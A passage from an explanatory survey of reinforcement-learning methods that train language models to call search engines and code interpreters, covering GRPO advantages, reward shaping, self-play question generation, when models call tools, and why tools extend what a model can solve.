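If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group contributes nothing except the small drift penalty. (Programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The same happens if all four succeed. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

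$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

Search-R1's GRPO runs used groups of five answers per question. If the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, 83% of groups contain both right and wrong answers, but if it has a 1% chance, only 5% do. Outcome rewards therefore give very little information about questions far beyond the model's current ability, and much of the later work on search training is aimed at this problem.

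### What Search-R1 found

Search-R1 appeared in March 2025 and was a small experiment by current standards. Its main models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The search engine covered a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returned three passages per query, and the model could take at most four actions. Training lasted 500 steps on one machine with eight graphics processors. The training questions came from Natural Questions (real Google queries) and HotpotQA (questions that require facts from more than one article). The test covered these two sets and five others.

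The table shows the share of answers that match exactly, averaged across all seven sets. The models trained by reinforcement learning start from base versions of Qwen2.5, which were not trained to follow instructions.

| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 0.134 | 0.181 | 0.227 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 0.270 | 0.304 | 0.281 |
| Search during reasoning, by prompting alone | 0.255 | 0.206 | 0.310 |
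| Reinforcement learning without search | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.357 |
| Search-R1 | 0.303 | 0.431 | 0.479 |

Prompting a 7B model to search as it reasoned did worse than the fixed retrieval pipeline, but training it to search did much better. The gain over fixed retrieval was largest on questions that combine several facts. It was 14.7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of such questions that was not in the training data, and 5.3 points on TriviaQA. One would expect this pattern if the model had learned to use one result to choose the next query.

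However, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from choosing searches and how much from practice at reading passages and giving short answers in the expected form. The retrieval pipeline had no training on these questions, and the comparison model trained by reinforcement learning could not search. Jin and colleagues did not test a fixed retrieval pipeline with the same training, which would have separated the two effects.

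Training without the loss mask lowered the 7B model's score from 0.431 to 0.343 and the 3B model's from 0.303 to 0.262. The 7B model trained without the mask still beat fixed retrieval, so the mask was not essential for learning to search, but it accounted for most of the masked model's lead.

GRPO learned faster than PPO, whose critic needs time to become useful, but GRPO's reward collapsed after many steps. For the 7B base model, PPO reached 0.431 and GRPO 0.350. For the other three models in this comparison, GRPO finished about one point ahead, measured at the last checkpoint before any collapse. The study's best-known result therefore depends on one combination of model and algorithm. With a single figure for each setting, it is hard to tell how much of that result was luck.

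Two further tests suggest that more information does not always help. The 7B model scored 0.400 when each search returned five passages, lower than with three, possibly because irrelevant text made searching less rewarding. With one passage, it scored 0.375. In GRPO, a model trained on groups of five attempts learned quickly but ended at 0.350, while one trained on single attempts, with no group to compare against, ended at 0.410.

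During training, the model's attempts became shorter for about 100 steps as it dropped filler text, then grew longer as it searched more often and each search added passages to the trajectory. It got no reward for the searches themselves, but attempts with searches succeeded more often, and this was enough to teach it to search more.

### Partial credit and live search

Under an exact-match reward, the answer "River Leine" scores zero if the reference answer is "Leine". *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead used the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the words of the two answers. One of the two words in "River Leine" is correct, so its precision is 0.5, and it includes every word of the reference, so its recall is 1. Its F1 score is therefore $2 \times 0.5 \times 1 / 1.5 \approx 0.67$. An answer with no overlap still earned 0.1 if the attempt followed the required format.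 With a reward like this, attempts in a group can score differently even when none is fully correct, so the model can still learn from them.

ReSearch trained with GRPO on a single dataset, MuSiQue, using 19,938 questions that require several steps. Its 7B model answered 22.3% of MuSiQue's test questions exactly, compared with 8.7% for the best prompting-only method. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which was not used in training, it scored 47.6%, compared with 27.9%. Search-R1 also improved on unfamiliar questions, but both studies used the same kind of search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

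The live web is a harder training environment because pages change, requests fail and search companies charge for queries. *KARL* (2026), a paper on training models to find knowledge, cites a 2025 project called DeepResearcher whose title refers to reinforcement learning in "real-world environments". The number of queries is a serious obstacle. Even Search-R1's PPO runs involved 256,000 attempts (500 batches of 512), which would require more than 750,000 queries at three searches each.

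Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe live search during training as unstable and prohibitively expensive, and replace it with a simulated web in *LiteResearcher*. They report that a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 71.3% on GAIA. A simulation also makes the environment repeatable, so two attempts at the same question differ because of what the model did, not because a page was down.

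### Imitation before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs in some attempts. If no attempt in a group includes a tool call, comparing the attempts cannot favour calling the tool. Cheng and colleagues found this problem in strong reasoning models with a Python interpreter. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, a 30B model from the Qwen3 family averaged 0.00 tool calls per attempt, yet its accuracy fell from 66.0% to 58.0% when the prompt offered the tool.

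Their solution was to train the model on a stronger model's trajectories before reinforcement learning. This stage is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each token the teacher wrote. They compared two teachers that were about equally accurate, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7. They used 16,000 trajectories from each to train the same 4B model:

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy on HMMT 2025 | Share of problems where the teacher used the tool | Student's calls per attempt | Student's tokens per attempt |
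|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.5% | 99.7% | 29.3 | 37,200 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 91.7% | 66.4% | 1.2 | 68,300 |

The student trained on GPT-OSS-120B's outputs was also more accurate than the one trained on MiniMax-M2.7's. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to GPT-OSS-120B's short snippets, which a small model can write reliably and which give it results to use at each step. A single error in one of MiniMax-M2.7's long programs can ruin the attempt. A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a smaller model can learn from it.

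The choice of problems mattered too. The researchers kept the problems on which the teacher did much better with the tool than without it. A model trained on these scored 75.0% on HMMT 2025, an American mathematics competition, against 69.6% for one trained on randomly chosen problems. On BeyondAIME the difference was only 1.2 points.

Imitation also damaged the model's ability to reason without the tool. After training only on trajectories with code, the 4B model's accuracy on BeyondAIME without tools fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its attempts hit the length limit. This model kept inventing the output of programs it could not run. Mixing in trajectories without code raised that accuracy to 49.0%. Removing trajectories longer than 16,000 tokens then raised the score on HMMT with tools from 78.3% to 82.5%.

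The length of the imitation stage decided whether reinforcement learning worked at all. Cheng and colleagues started it from three checkpoints of the 30B model:

- After 1 pass through the teacher's data, the model called the tool often but badly. Reinforcement learning amplified the bad habits and then collapsed.
- After 8 passes, its calls contributed useful results, and training remained stable.
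- After 16 passes, it solved more problems on the first try than after 8, but training collapsed again.

The researchers trace the last failure to a mismatch between the software that generates the attempts and the software that calculates the updates. The two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, which distorts the ratio $\rho_t$. The mismatch was about five times as large after 16 passes as after 8. Tool results make it worse because the model would not have written them itself, and it is more likely to produce very improbable tokens after unfamiliar text.

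Cheng and colleagues therefore chose the starting point by the length of attempts and by pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ tries. Pass@k is suitable because GRPO needs at least one success in a group. They also made only one update per batch of attempts, because four led to collapse.

As in Search-R1, training gave no reward for calling the tool. It relied on olympiad-level problems that are hard to solve without the interpreter. After training, the 4B model scored 96.7% on the 2025 AIME and 71.3% on BeyondAIME with the interpreter, and 79.2% and 58.5% without it. Before training, it had scored 82.5% and 54.3% without tools. Most of the improvement therefore depends on having the interpreter, and without it the model did slightly worse on the AIME than before training.

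These results concern code. A search engine, unlike an interpreter, returns long, noisy text that may be wrong. Many search projects nevertheless follow the same order, with supervised fine-tuning first and then reinforcement learning. *FALCA* (2026) lists WebDancer, WebSailor and WebExplorer among the models trained this way. Search-R1 and ReSearch show that a model can learn to search without a teacher if the questions are easy enough for it to succeed sometimes. When questions take dozens of searches, early successes may be too rare for the model to learn from.

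### Synthetic questions and self-play

Training for longer searches requires harder questions, and the largest developers have published little about theirs. *OpenSeeker* (2026), an academic project that released its own questions and trajectories, points out that Moonshot AI and MiniMax released their models' parameters but not their training data. *QUEST* (2026), one of the more fully documented open projects, trained models with 2 to 35 billion parameters on about 8,000 synthetic tasks. Each task had a tree of criteria for scoring the answer automatically, and training combined an extra stage of pretraining with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

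*SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) removed the human questions and the teacher. It uses self-play, in which one model writes questions and also learns to answer them. To write a question, the model starts from a random document in a collection of about 15 million, follows links between facts in different documents, and asks something that should require the whole chain to answer. A frozen copy of the original model rejects questions with unsupported answers and those it can answer without searching.

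For each question that passes, the model makes eight attempts, and the frozen copy judges the answers. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the question earns a reward of only 0.2. Otherwise, its reward depends on the smallest number of different queries in any successful attempt, $h_{\min}$:

$$r = 0.2 + 0.8 \times \min\left(\frac{h_{\min}}{10},\, 1\right)$$

Suppose three attempts succeed with 4, 6 and 9 queries. Then $h_{\min}$ is 4 and the reward for the question is 0.52. If a fourth attempt finds the answer with one query, $h_{\min}$ falls to 1 and the reward drops to 0.28, because the question has a shortcut.

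Earlier self-play systems judged a question's difficulty by its success rate and gave the highest reward to questions solved about half the time. When Tan and colleagues tried this reward, $h_{\min}$ settled at 2 or 3 as the model improved, whereas it stayed between 8 and 10 under their own reward.

A second rule penalizes opening too many documents. Opening documents often led to correct answers, so training reinforced it, and the model began opening far more than it needed. As in the Uranus example, but on a larger scale, wasteful actions get full credit without the penalty whenever the attempt succeeds. In attempts with at least twice as many openings as searches, 56.3% of the extra openings went to documents the model had already opened. The penalty starts at 1.5 openings per search and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at 2.5, so a correct answer with eight openings and four searches earns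 0.75 instead of 1.

The updates use GRPO, with tool results masked and the same advantage for every token the model wrote. After 20 rounds, a 9B model's score on BrowseComp-Plus had doubled:

| Version of the 9B model | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30.1% |
| Self-play with the success-rate reward | 45.2% |
| With chains of evidence added | 53.3% |
| With the search-depth reward added as well | 57.7% |
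| With the penalty for excess openings as well | 60.2% |

Plain self-play accounts for half of the gain. The full method also raised a 27B model from 54.5% to 72.3%. A 32B version of Search-R1 scored 10.4% on the same test. The gap gives a rough idea of the field's progress since March 2025, although the newer models also started from much stronger versions of Qwen.

The skill transferred less well to the live web. On BrowseComp, the 9B model improved by 7.8 points, from 20.9% to 28.8%, compared with 30.1 points on BrowseComp-Plus. The 27B model gained 15.5 points. BrowseComp-Plus uses a different collection from the one in training, so the model had not simply memorised documents, but as in training, the collection is fixed and the search tool is similar.

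Self-play replaces human labour with computation. Each starting document can lead to eight proposed questions and 64 attempts to answer them, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt. Only 16 of these 72 proposals and answer attempts go into the update. The method also depends on a 9B or 27B model to judge its own questions. GLM-5, a larger model, classified 78.6% of 10,000 questions from the trained 9B model as requiring several documents and 15.0% as having a shortcut. For the untrained model with a plain prompt, the figures were 24.2% and 47.1%.

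Tan and colleagues tested their models without compaction, so their before-and-after comparisons measure only the effect of training. Comparisons between developers are harder to interpret because the harness also affects the score. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that, without further training, the model's score on BrowseComp rose from 55.3% with a plain history to 62.0% when the harness shortened everything except the five latest rounds, and to 75.9% when the harness also periodically cleared the whole history.

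### Credit for single steps

A single advantage for the whole attempt becomes a less accurate measure of each step as the search gets longer. If an attempt with 50 queries goes wrong at the third, recovers at the thirtieth and ends in a correct answer, GRPO will reinforce the mistake and the recovery equally.

*CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets the model ask for feedback partway through a search. The same model, acting as a critic, reads the attempt so far and suggests a next step. To teach this, the researchers had a teacher model find the first mistake in failed attempts, then write the feedback and a continuation. They kept the repaired attempts that reached the right answer.

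The request for feedback also marks a place where credit can change. For a successful attempt with advantage $A$, the training program uses

$$\tilde{A}_t = \begin{cases} \max(A - \lambda g,\, 0) & \text{before the request} \\ A & \text{during the request} \\ A + \lambda g & \text{after the feedback} \end{cases}$$

Here $g$ is a capped estimate of how much more often attempts succeed with feedback than without it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If $A$ is 1, $g$ is 0.4 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, tokens before the request get an advantage of 0.8 and tokens after the feedback get 1.2. The early mistake therefore still gets positive credit, but less than the repair. The adjustment applies only if $g$ is positive, so when feedback doesn't help, all tokens keep the same advantage.

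A 7B model trained with imitation and ordinary GRPO averaged 49.7% exact matches on seven question sets, and the full method reached 52.5%. The feedback, the extra rewards and the adjusted credit all contributed to those 2.8 points. A rival method, IGPO, credits each step for the information gained. Liu and colleagues used it to train a model from the same starting point, and that model averaged 50.4%, 0.7 points above ordinary GRPO.

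Most of these questions need only a few searches, so there is little chance of rewarding a bad step along with good ones. Giving credit to individual steps should matter more in searches with dozens or hundreds of calls, but it also carries a risk. Search-R1's crude reward measured the result its developers wanted, whereas each intermediate reward is a guess about which steps are useful, and a model can learn to satisfy that guess without answering more questions correctly.

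## What decides when a model calls a tool

A model opens a search request by generating a marker, which is a token like any other. Training raises or lowers that token's probability depending on how well attempts with searches scored. A model's search habits therefore largely reflect what scored well in training, rather than a rule about when to search.

A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose the model either searches once or answers from memory. It searches with probability $u$, and its chance of success is $a$ with the search and $b$ without it. The average reward is $J = ua + (1-u)b$. If $z$ is the log-odds of searching, $\log\frac{u}{1-u}$, then

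$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = u(1-u)(a-b)$$

Training makes the model more likely to search if searching helps ($a > b$) and less likely if it hurts. If the model does equally well either way, training doesn't discourage searching. The probability of searching, $u$, also changes slowly when it is close to 0 or 1. At $u = 0.01$, the factor $u(1-u)$ is about 25 times smaller than at $u = 0.5$.

### Changing the search engine

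In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) varied the benefit of searching by changing the search engine. They trained the 7B base version of Qwen2.5 with PPO, using each of four search engines on the same copy of Wikipedia. The first returned random passages. The second was BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The other two used E5, which compares vectors that represent the meaning of the query and of each passage, one with an exact search and the other with a faster approximate search.

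The table gives averages over seven question sets. Recall measures how much of the relevant material the engine finds.

| Engine | Recall | Exact matches | Searches during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.000 | 0.241 | Soon stopped |
| BM25 | 0.176 | 0.352 | Kept increasing |
| E5, approximate | 0.261 | 0.379 | Moderate |
| E5, exact | 0.304 | 0.430 | Moderate |

The model that received random passages ended up answering from memory. Its score is close to the 0.276 that the Search-R1 study reported for the same model trained without search. With BM25, one query often failed to find the answer, but several reworded queries might succeed, so the model learned to search more. With E5, it needed fewer searches.

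"Weak" and "strong" describe the engines' average performance, however. The model trained with BM25 outscored the one trained with approximate E5 on two datasets whose questions combine several facts, by 0.404 to 0.372 on HotpotQA and 0.370 to 0.287 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

The researchers then tested the models trained with BM25 and E5 using different search engines, including Google. The test had 512 questions from three sets: Bamboogle (questions that combine two facts), GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The scores below are averages over the three trained models.

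| Engine at test time | Bamboogle | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.277 | 0.295 | 0.254 |
| E5, approximate | 0.411 | 0.293 | 0.175 |
| E5, exact | 0.429 | 0.295 | 0.259 |
| Google | 0.528 | 0.313 | 0.582 |

The search engine used in testing mattered much more than the one used in training. When tested with Google, the model trained with BM25 scored 0.540 on SimpleQA, and both models trained with E5 scored 0.603. Jin and colleagues describe the gains from stronger engines as consistent, but in their table approximate E5 did worse than BM25 on SimpleQA, and Google added only about four correct answers on the 198 GPQA questions.

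These scores measure only accuracy, so they show that a model can use an unfamiliar engine but not whether it adjusts how often it searches. The test also left out the model trained on random passages, and a better engine cannot help that model if it no longer searches at all.

What a model learned before search training matters too. Jin and colleagues gave the same training to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to write long chains of thought. It rarely searched at first, so few attempts could show that searching helped. With PPO it learned slowly and reached 0.344, against 0.434 for the general-purpose model. With GRPO its training collapsed, and it finished at 0.100. They attribute the rare searches to the model's difficulty following instructions about how to format a search request. Whatever the reason, the small value of $u(1-u)$ would slow learning.

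Rewarding the model for good searches did not help much. In one experiment, a failed attempt earned an extra 0.1 if the search engine had returned a passage containing the answer. With PPO, the average score fell from 0.389 to 0.340 for the 3B model and from 0.434 to 0.419 for the 7B model. With GRPO, scores changed by at most one percentage point. This is probably because the reward for a correct answer already favours queries that find it.

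### Rewarding earlier calls

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, tried to directly change when a model calls a tool. They trained Qwen3-8B with a Python interpreter on 10,000 mathematics problems, using a variant of GRPO and eight attempts per problem. The model tended to reason in text and run code only near the end, to calculate or check its answer. They wanted it to run code earlier and use the results to explore the problem.

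They began by adding a bonus to the reward. Let $p_i$ be the position, in tokens, of the first call in attempt $i$. A correct attempt that used code earned

$$R_i = 1 + r'_i, \qquad r'_i = \delta \cdot \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{p_i - \mathrm{mean}(p)}{\mathrm{std}(p)},\, -c,\, c\right)$$

With a negative $\delta$, an early call raises the reward and a late one lowers it. The bonus looks harmless if it is small, but GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. When every attempt in a group is correct and uses code, this gives

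$$A_i = \frac{(1 + r'_i) - (1 + \mathrm{mean}(r'))}{\mathrm{std}(r')} = \frac{r'_i - \mathrm{mean}(r')}{\mathrm{std}(r')}$$

The reward for correctness cancels because every attempt earned it, leaving only the bonus. The division then scales the bonus up to the size of an ordinary advantage. Making $\delta$ smaller doesn't help, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If no value reaches the clipping limits, the result for any negative $\delta$ is

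$$A_i = -\frac{p_i - \mathrm{mean}(p)}{\mathrm{std}(p)}$$

Suppose four attempts are all correct and $\delta$ is −0.1:

| First call at token | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.11 | +1.07 |
| 2,000 | 1.05 | +0.53 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 6,000 | 0.84 | −1.60 |

Setting $\delta$ to −0.01 would make the rewards almost equal but leave the advantages unchanged. The last attempt gets a large negative advantage even though its answer is right. Without the bonus, this group would not have affected training, apart from any drift penalty. As the model improves, more groups contain only correct answers, so more of the updates depend only on timing. In Lin and Xu's experiment, training became unstable and the reward collapsed.

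Their solution, advantage shaping policy optimisation (ASPO), calculates the advantage from correctness first and adjusts it afterwards. For correct attempts that use code,

$$A_i = A_{\text{correct},i} + \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\delta \cdot \frac{p_i - \mathrm{mean}(p)}{\mathrm{mean}(L)},\, -kA_{\text{correct},i},\, kA_{\text{correct},i}\right)$$

where $L$ is the length of an attempt and $k$ is less than 1. The adjustment can never exceed a fraction $k$ of the advantage for correctness, so a correct answer with a positive advantage keeps a positive one. If every attempt is correct, $A_{\text{correct}}$ is zero, the limits are zero as well, and the group again has no effect.

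Suppose instead that three of four attempts are correct, with first calls at tokens 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 and an average length of 10,000 tokens. Each correct attempt starts with an advantage of 0.58. With $\delta = -2$ and $k = 0.7$, one of the two settings that Lin and Xu tested, the advantages become 0.98, 0.58 and 0.18. Training still reinforces all three correct attempts, but it most strongly reinforces the one with the earliest call.

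With ASPO, the model used code earlier and more often on the 2025 AIME. The first call came at about 1,000 tokens on average instead of 4,000, and the number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On the last problem of the exam, the number of attempts that used code rose from 12 of 16 to all 16, and the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13.

The model made more than twice as many calls, but its accuracy did not change measurably. Lin and Xu had suggested that earlier calls might lead the model to new ways of solving problems, but there was no sign in the exam scores that this helped. Lin and Xu inspected many attempts and found no meaningless code written just to earn the incentive. The result comes from one 8B model on 30 problems, so earlier code might still help on other tasks.

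### Needless and missed calls

A tool call takes time, often costs money and adds text to the context. A reward based only on correct answers does not depend on any of these. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports how often six open models called tools under different prompts. Qwen3-4B reached 84.3% accuracy with 1,390 calls under one prompt and 83.6% with 83 calls under another, so over 90% of the calls under the first prompt brought almost no benefit.

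But a prompt that reduces needless calls by one model can make another skip useful ones. In the same experiments, the 70B Llama model scored 77.8% with 1,243 calls and 36.7% with 385. Qwen3-32B fell from 89.4% with 1,797 calls to 70.1% with 58.

Some models call a tool even when none of the available tools can help. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) gave models requests for which every tool was irrelevant. The best models still called one in 19.8% of cases on average, and the error rate of open models reached 37.5%. According to the study, gaps in reasoning are the likely cause. The models might also have seen too few irrelevant tools in training to learn not to call them.

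*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on questions with answers but less likely to abstain, or say they did not know, on questions without answers. The problem was worse in reasoning models, when search results were noisy, and in conversations with several turns. Models abstained more often when the results contained evidence against an answer, which suggests that they had trouble treating a failed search as a reason to stop. Search-R1's reward does not encourage abstaining, since a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero.

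One remedy is to charge for calls during training. If each search reduces the reward by $\kappa$, the earlier equation becomes

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = u(1-u)(a - b - \kappa)$$

The model then learns to search only where the expected gain exceeds $\kappa$. With $\kappa$ at 0.05, it would keep a search that raises its chance of success from 40% to 80% but drop one that raises it from 90% to 93%. Dropping the second search saves a call but loses three correct answers in every hundred. The right $\kappa$ depends on how much a mistake matters to the user and the task.

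*SAAS* (2026) trains models not to search when they could answer from memory, and to stop searching once they have enough information. Compared with GRPO training based on final answers alone, SAAS reduced both kinds of unnecessary searching. In one example, both models answered correctly, but the GRPO model kept sending queries before it answered. To apply such training, developers have to find out which questions the model can answer from memory, and that changes with every new version.

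A penalty in the reward can cause the same problem as Lin and Xu's bonus. If every attempt in a group is correct, GRPO scales even a small difference in penalties up to a full-sized advantage. Still, SearchMaster's score improved with its penalty for opening too many documents. That penalty applies only above a set limit, so if all the attempts in a group are correct and stay below it, each gets an advantage of zero. Lin and Xu's bonus, by contrast, ranked correct attempts by timing in every group.

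Models can also fail to call a tool they need because they keep using the ones they were trained with. In *ToolAnchor*, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave three new image tools to Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained for text searches, and compared it with two general-purpose models on 100 questions about images. The table shows the average number of calls per question.

| Tool | Tongyi DeepResearch | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct |
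|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 24.18 | 7.50 | 5.14 |
| Image description (new) | 1.84 | 1.88 | 2.37 |
| Locating objects in an image (new) | 0.37 | 1.43 | 1.68 |
| Cropping and searching by image (new) | 0.78 | 1.69 | 1.02 |

Liu and colleagues call this behavioural inertia. The search model made over three times as many web searches as Gemini and seldom located objects in the image. It did use the image-description tool about as often as Gemini, so it did not avoid new tools altogether.

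They also tested whether changing one decision could make a failed attempt succeed. In each of 100 failed attempts, a stronger model picked a step and replaced the reasoning and action there, then Tongyi DeepResearch continued on its own. On the image questions, it succeeded in 23% of cases with Gemini's replacements and 17% with GPT-5's, compared with 11% when it resumed from its own original step. Tongyi DeepResearch could therefore have completed some of the failed tasks if it had made a better decision at one step. However, the replacements changed the reasoning as well as the tool, so the gain can't be attributed to tool choice alone.

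### How much the reasoning between calls contributes

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, argue that training a model to reason and to use tools at the same time makes it worse at both. They trained one version of a model on its tool-call tokens alone, one on all its other tokens and one on both. They estimated each version's chance of answering a question correctly from 50 attempts and converted it to log-odds, $z$. In their equations, the interaction between reasoning and tool use works out as

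$$\lambda = z_{\text{both}} - z_{\text{reasoning}} - z_{\text{tools}} + z_{\text{untrained}}$$

A negative value means that joint training yields a smaller gain than the two separate gains added together. The researchers found mostly negative values, which they interpret as interference.

$\lambda$ can also be negative when both kinds of training teach the model to solve the same questions. Suppose the untrained model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, each specialised version 80% and the jointly trained version 90%. Joint training gives the best result, yet $\lambda$ is about −2.0. Li and colleagues found negative values mainly on questions that each specialised version could already solve, which is where this overlap would produce them.

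They also compared the gradients from reasoning and tool-call tokens, which were nearly at right angles. A small step along either gradient therefore has little effect on the other objective. If the two gradients are equally long, a step along their average improves each objective about 71% as much as a step of the same length along that objective's own gradient. This could slow learning, but it does not show that one skill damages the other. *MCPDisCo* (2026) similarly describes the trade-off as a failure of joint training, not an inherent incompatibility, and notes that even opposing gradients do not prove that one ability will get worse as the other improves.

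The strongest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who froze the original model and trained two small sets of added parameters, one for tokens inside a tool call and one for everything else. Starting from the 3B base model, this raised the average score on the seven question sets from 0.303 to 0.405. A single added set of the same total size did about as well as ordinary training, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain.

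However, a simpler change may produce part of the gain. Jin and colleagues raised the same base model's score from 0.312 to 0.382 with GRPO by adding a reward for correct formatting, without using separate parameters. That reward did not help the instruction-tuned 3B model, which improved from 0.336 to 0.399 with separate parameters.

A further test measured what reasoning contributes. With only the reasoning parameters switched on, the 3B model scored 0.448 on Natural Questions, almost the same as with both sets, and 0.359 on HotpotQA, compared with about 0.39 for the full method. With only the tool parameters, it scored 0.372 and 0.283. Training the text of the queries therefore mattered less than training the rest of the output. However, "reasoning" here includes reading the results, writing the answer and producing the marker that opens a search, so it also includes the decision to search.

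Li and colleagues report the same trends in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Their experiments can't show whether a much larger model would have enough capacity to learn both skills without conflict, or would have the same problem on harder tasks.

In *Selection-Based Structured Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Apple and Carnegie Mellon studied small models that answer questions about images. They replaced free reasoning entirely with a choice of six prewritten sentences. Three lead to a tool call. One of these, for example, states that the model recognises the subject but lacks a fact and should look it up. The other three lead to an answer from the image, general knowledge or the evidence gathered so far.

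Before each action, the model scores every sentence $r_i$ by the average log-probability of its $K_i$ tokens, given the history $h$:

$$S(r_i \mid h) = \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{j=1}^{K_i} \log p(r_{i,j} \mid h, r_{i,<j})$$

It then samples one sentence, with higher-scoring sentences more likely to be chosen, and the harness inserts that sentence into the context. The model still writes the search query or answer. Because the sentences are known in advance, the software can score all their tokens in parallel, which cuts the average reasoning time per step from 0.90 to 0.06 seconds.

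| 4B model, average over seven tests | Correct |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no reasoning | 58.91% |
| GRPO, free reasoning | 58.65% |
| GRPO, choice of six sentences | 61.37% |
| GSPO, free reasoning | 60.45% |
| GSPO, choice of six sentences | 58.60% |
| SAPO, free reasoning | 61.26% |
| SAPO, choice of six sentences | 60.46% |

With GRPO, free reasoning did no better than no reasoning, and the fixed sentences did best. With GSPO and SAPO, two related algorithms, free reasoning did slightly better than the fixed sentences. The sentences improved a 2B model's score by 1.3 points with GRPO. Small models probably lose little accuracy and save a lot of time when they choose among six fixed sentences instead of reasoning freely.

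The chosen sentence affects what happens next. In 99.9% of steps, the model took the kind of action the sentence called for, partly because training rewarded that match. Choosing a sentence therefore amounts to deciding whether to call a tool, and which one. When the only sentence available was "I am a helpful assistant," accuracy fell to 37.24%.

The effect of reasoning before acting varies by model. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 28.8% to 51.9% under one prompt and cut its tool calls from 1,438 to 841. Under the same prompt, Qwen3-32B's accuracy barely changed, from 89.4% to 88.6%. The 70B Llama model stopped calling tools altogether, and its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 56.0%.

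Zhu and colleagues did not test large models or long chains of thought. Judging by the speed they report, their 4B model's free reasoning averaged about 65 tokens per step, and training allowed at most ten rounds of interaction per question. Six fixed sentences can guide the next action but leave no record of what a search has already ruled out. MiniMax's tests of its much larger M2 model suggest that such a record can matter a great deal in longer searches.

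## Why tools widen what a model can solve

A model may score higher with a tool because it solves the same problems more reliably or because it solves problems it could not solve before. Lin and Xu, in the paper that introduced ASPO, argue that tools let models solve new problems. They give a mathematical proof and an experiment, both in response to a pessimistic claim about reinforcement learning on text alone.

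### The claim about text-only training

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does in some attempts, so it may add little that is new. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Invisible Leash?* that current training mostly makes a model more reliable on questions it could already answer.

The support of a model $p$ is the set of all texts $y$ that it could produce for a prompt $x$, however unlikely:

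$$\mathrm{supp}(p) = \{\, y : p(y \mid x) > 0 \,\}$$

Let $q$ be the base model and $\pi_\theta$ the same model after reinforcement learning on text. Lin and Xu start from a theorem in an early version of the *Invisible Leash* paper:

$$\mathrm{supp}(\pi_\theta) \subseteq \mathrm{supp}(q)$$

If the base model gives a correct solution zero probability, that solution never appears in training, and training cannot reinforce it.

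Taken literally, the theorem rules out very little. As the current version of the paper explains, the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero. Every text of finite length is therefore in the support of every such model, including solutions so improbable that nobody will ever sample them. A more useful definition sets a threshold $\varepsilon$:

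$$\mathrm{supp}_\varepsilon(p) = \{\, y : p(y \mid x) \ge \varepsilon \,\}$$

Wu and colleagues support this with experiments that apply the idea to questions instead of texts. They count a question as within reach if at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the question counts as within reach with probability $1-(1-s)^n$. For a question with $s = 0.001$, that is 23% with 256 attempts and over 99.9% with 8,192, so which questions seem out of reach depends on the number of attempts.

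Researchers comparing trained models with their base models often allow thousands of attempts at each question. One version of ProRL, a small reasoning model, solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, yet with 2,048 attempts both the base and trained models solved every puzzle. Researchers still disagree about how much training adds, and some argue that it adds more in fields where the base model has had little practice.

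### A value the model cannot guess

Lin and Xu's proof compares a text-only model $q_{\text{text}}$ with the same model connected to a tool, $p_{\text{tool}}$. The tool is a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of $m$ bits for each new input and the same string whenever it gets that input again. Suppose a solution $y^*$ has to include the oracle's output for $x$. The model with the tool makes one call and copies the result. The text-only model has to guess, so

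$$q_{\text{text}}(y^* \mid x) = p_{\text{tool}}(y^* \mid x) \times 2^{-m}$$

With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 possible strings, so a guess is right about once in a million tries. If the model with the tool writes the solution in half of its attempts, the text-only model writes it with probability 0.0000005. For any threshold between these two probabilities, such as 0.001, the solution is in the empirical support of the model with the tool but not in that of the text-only model. Even with 256 attempts, the text-only model has only about a 1 in 8,200 chance of writing the solution at least once.

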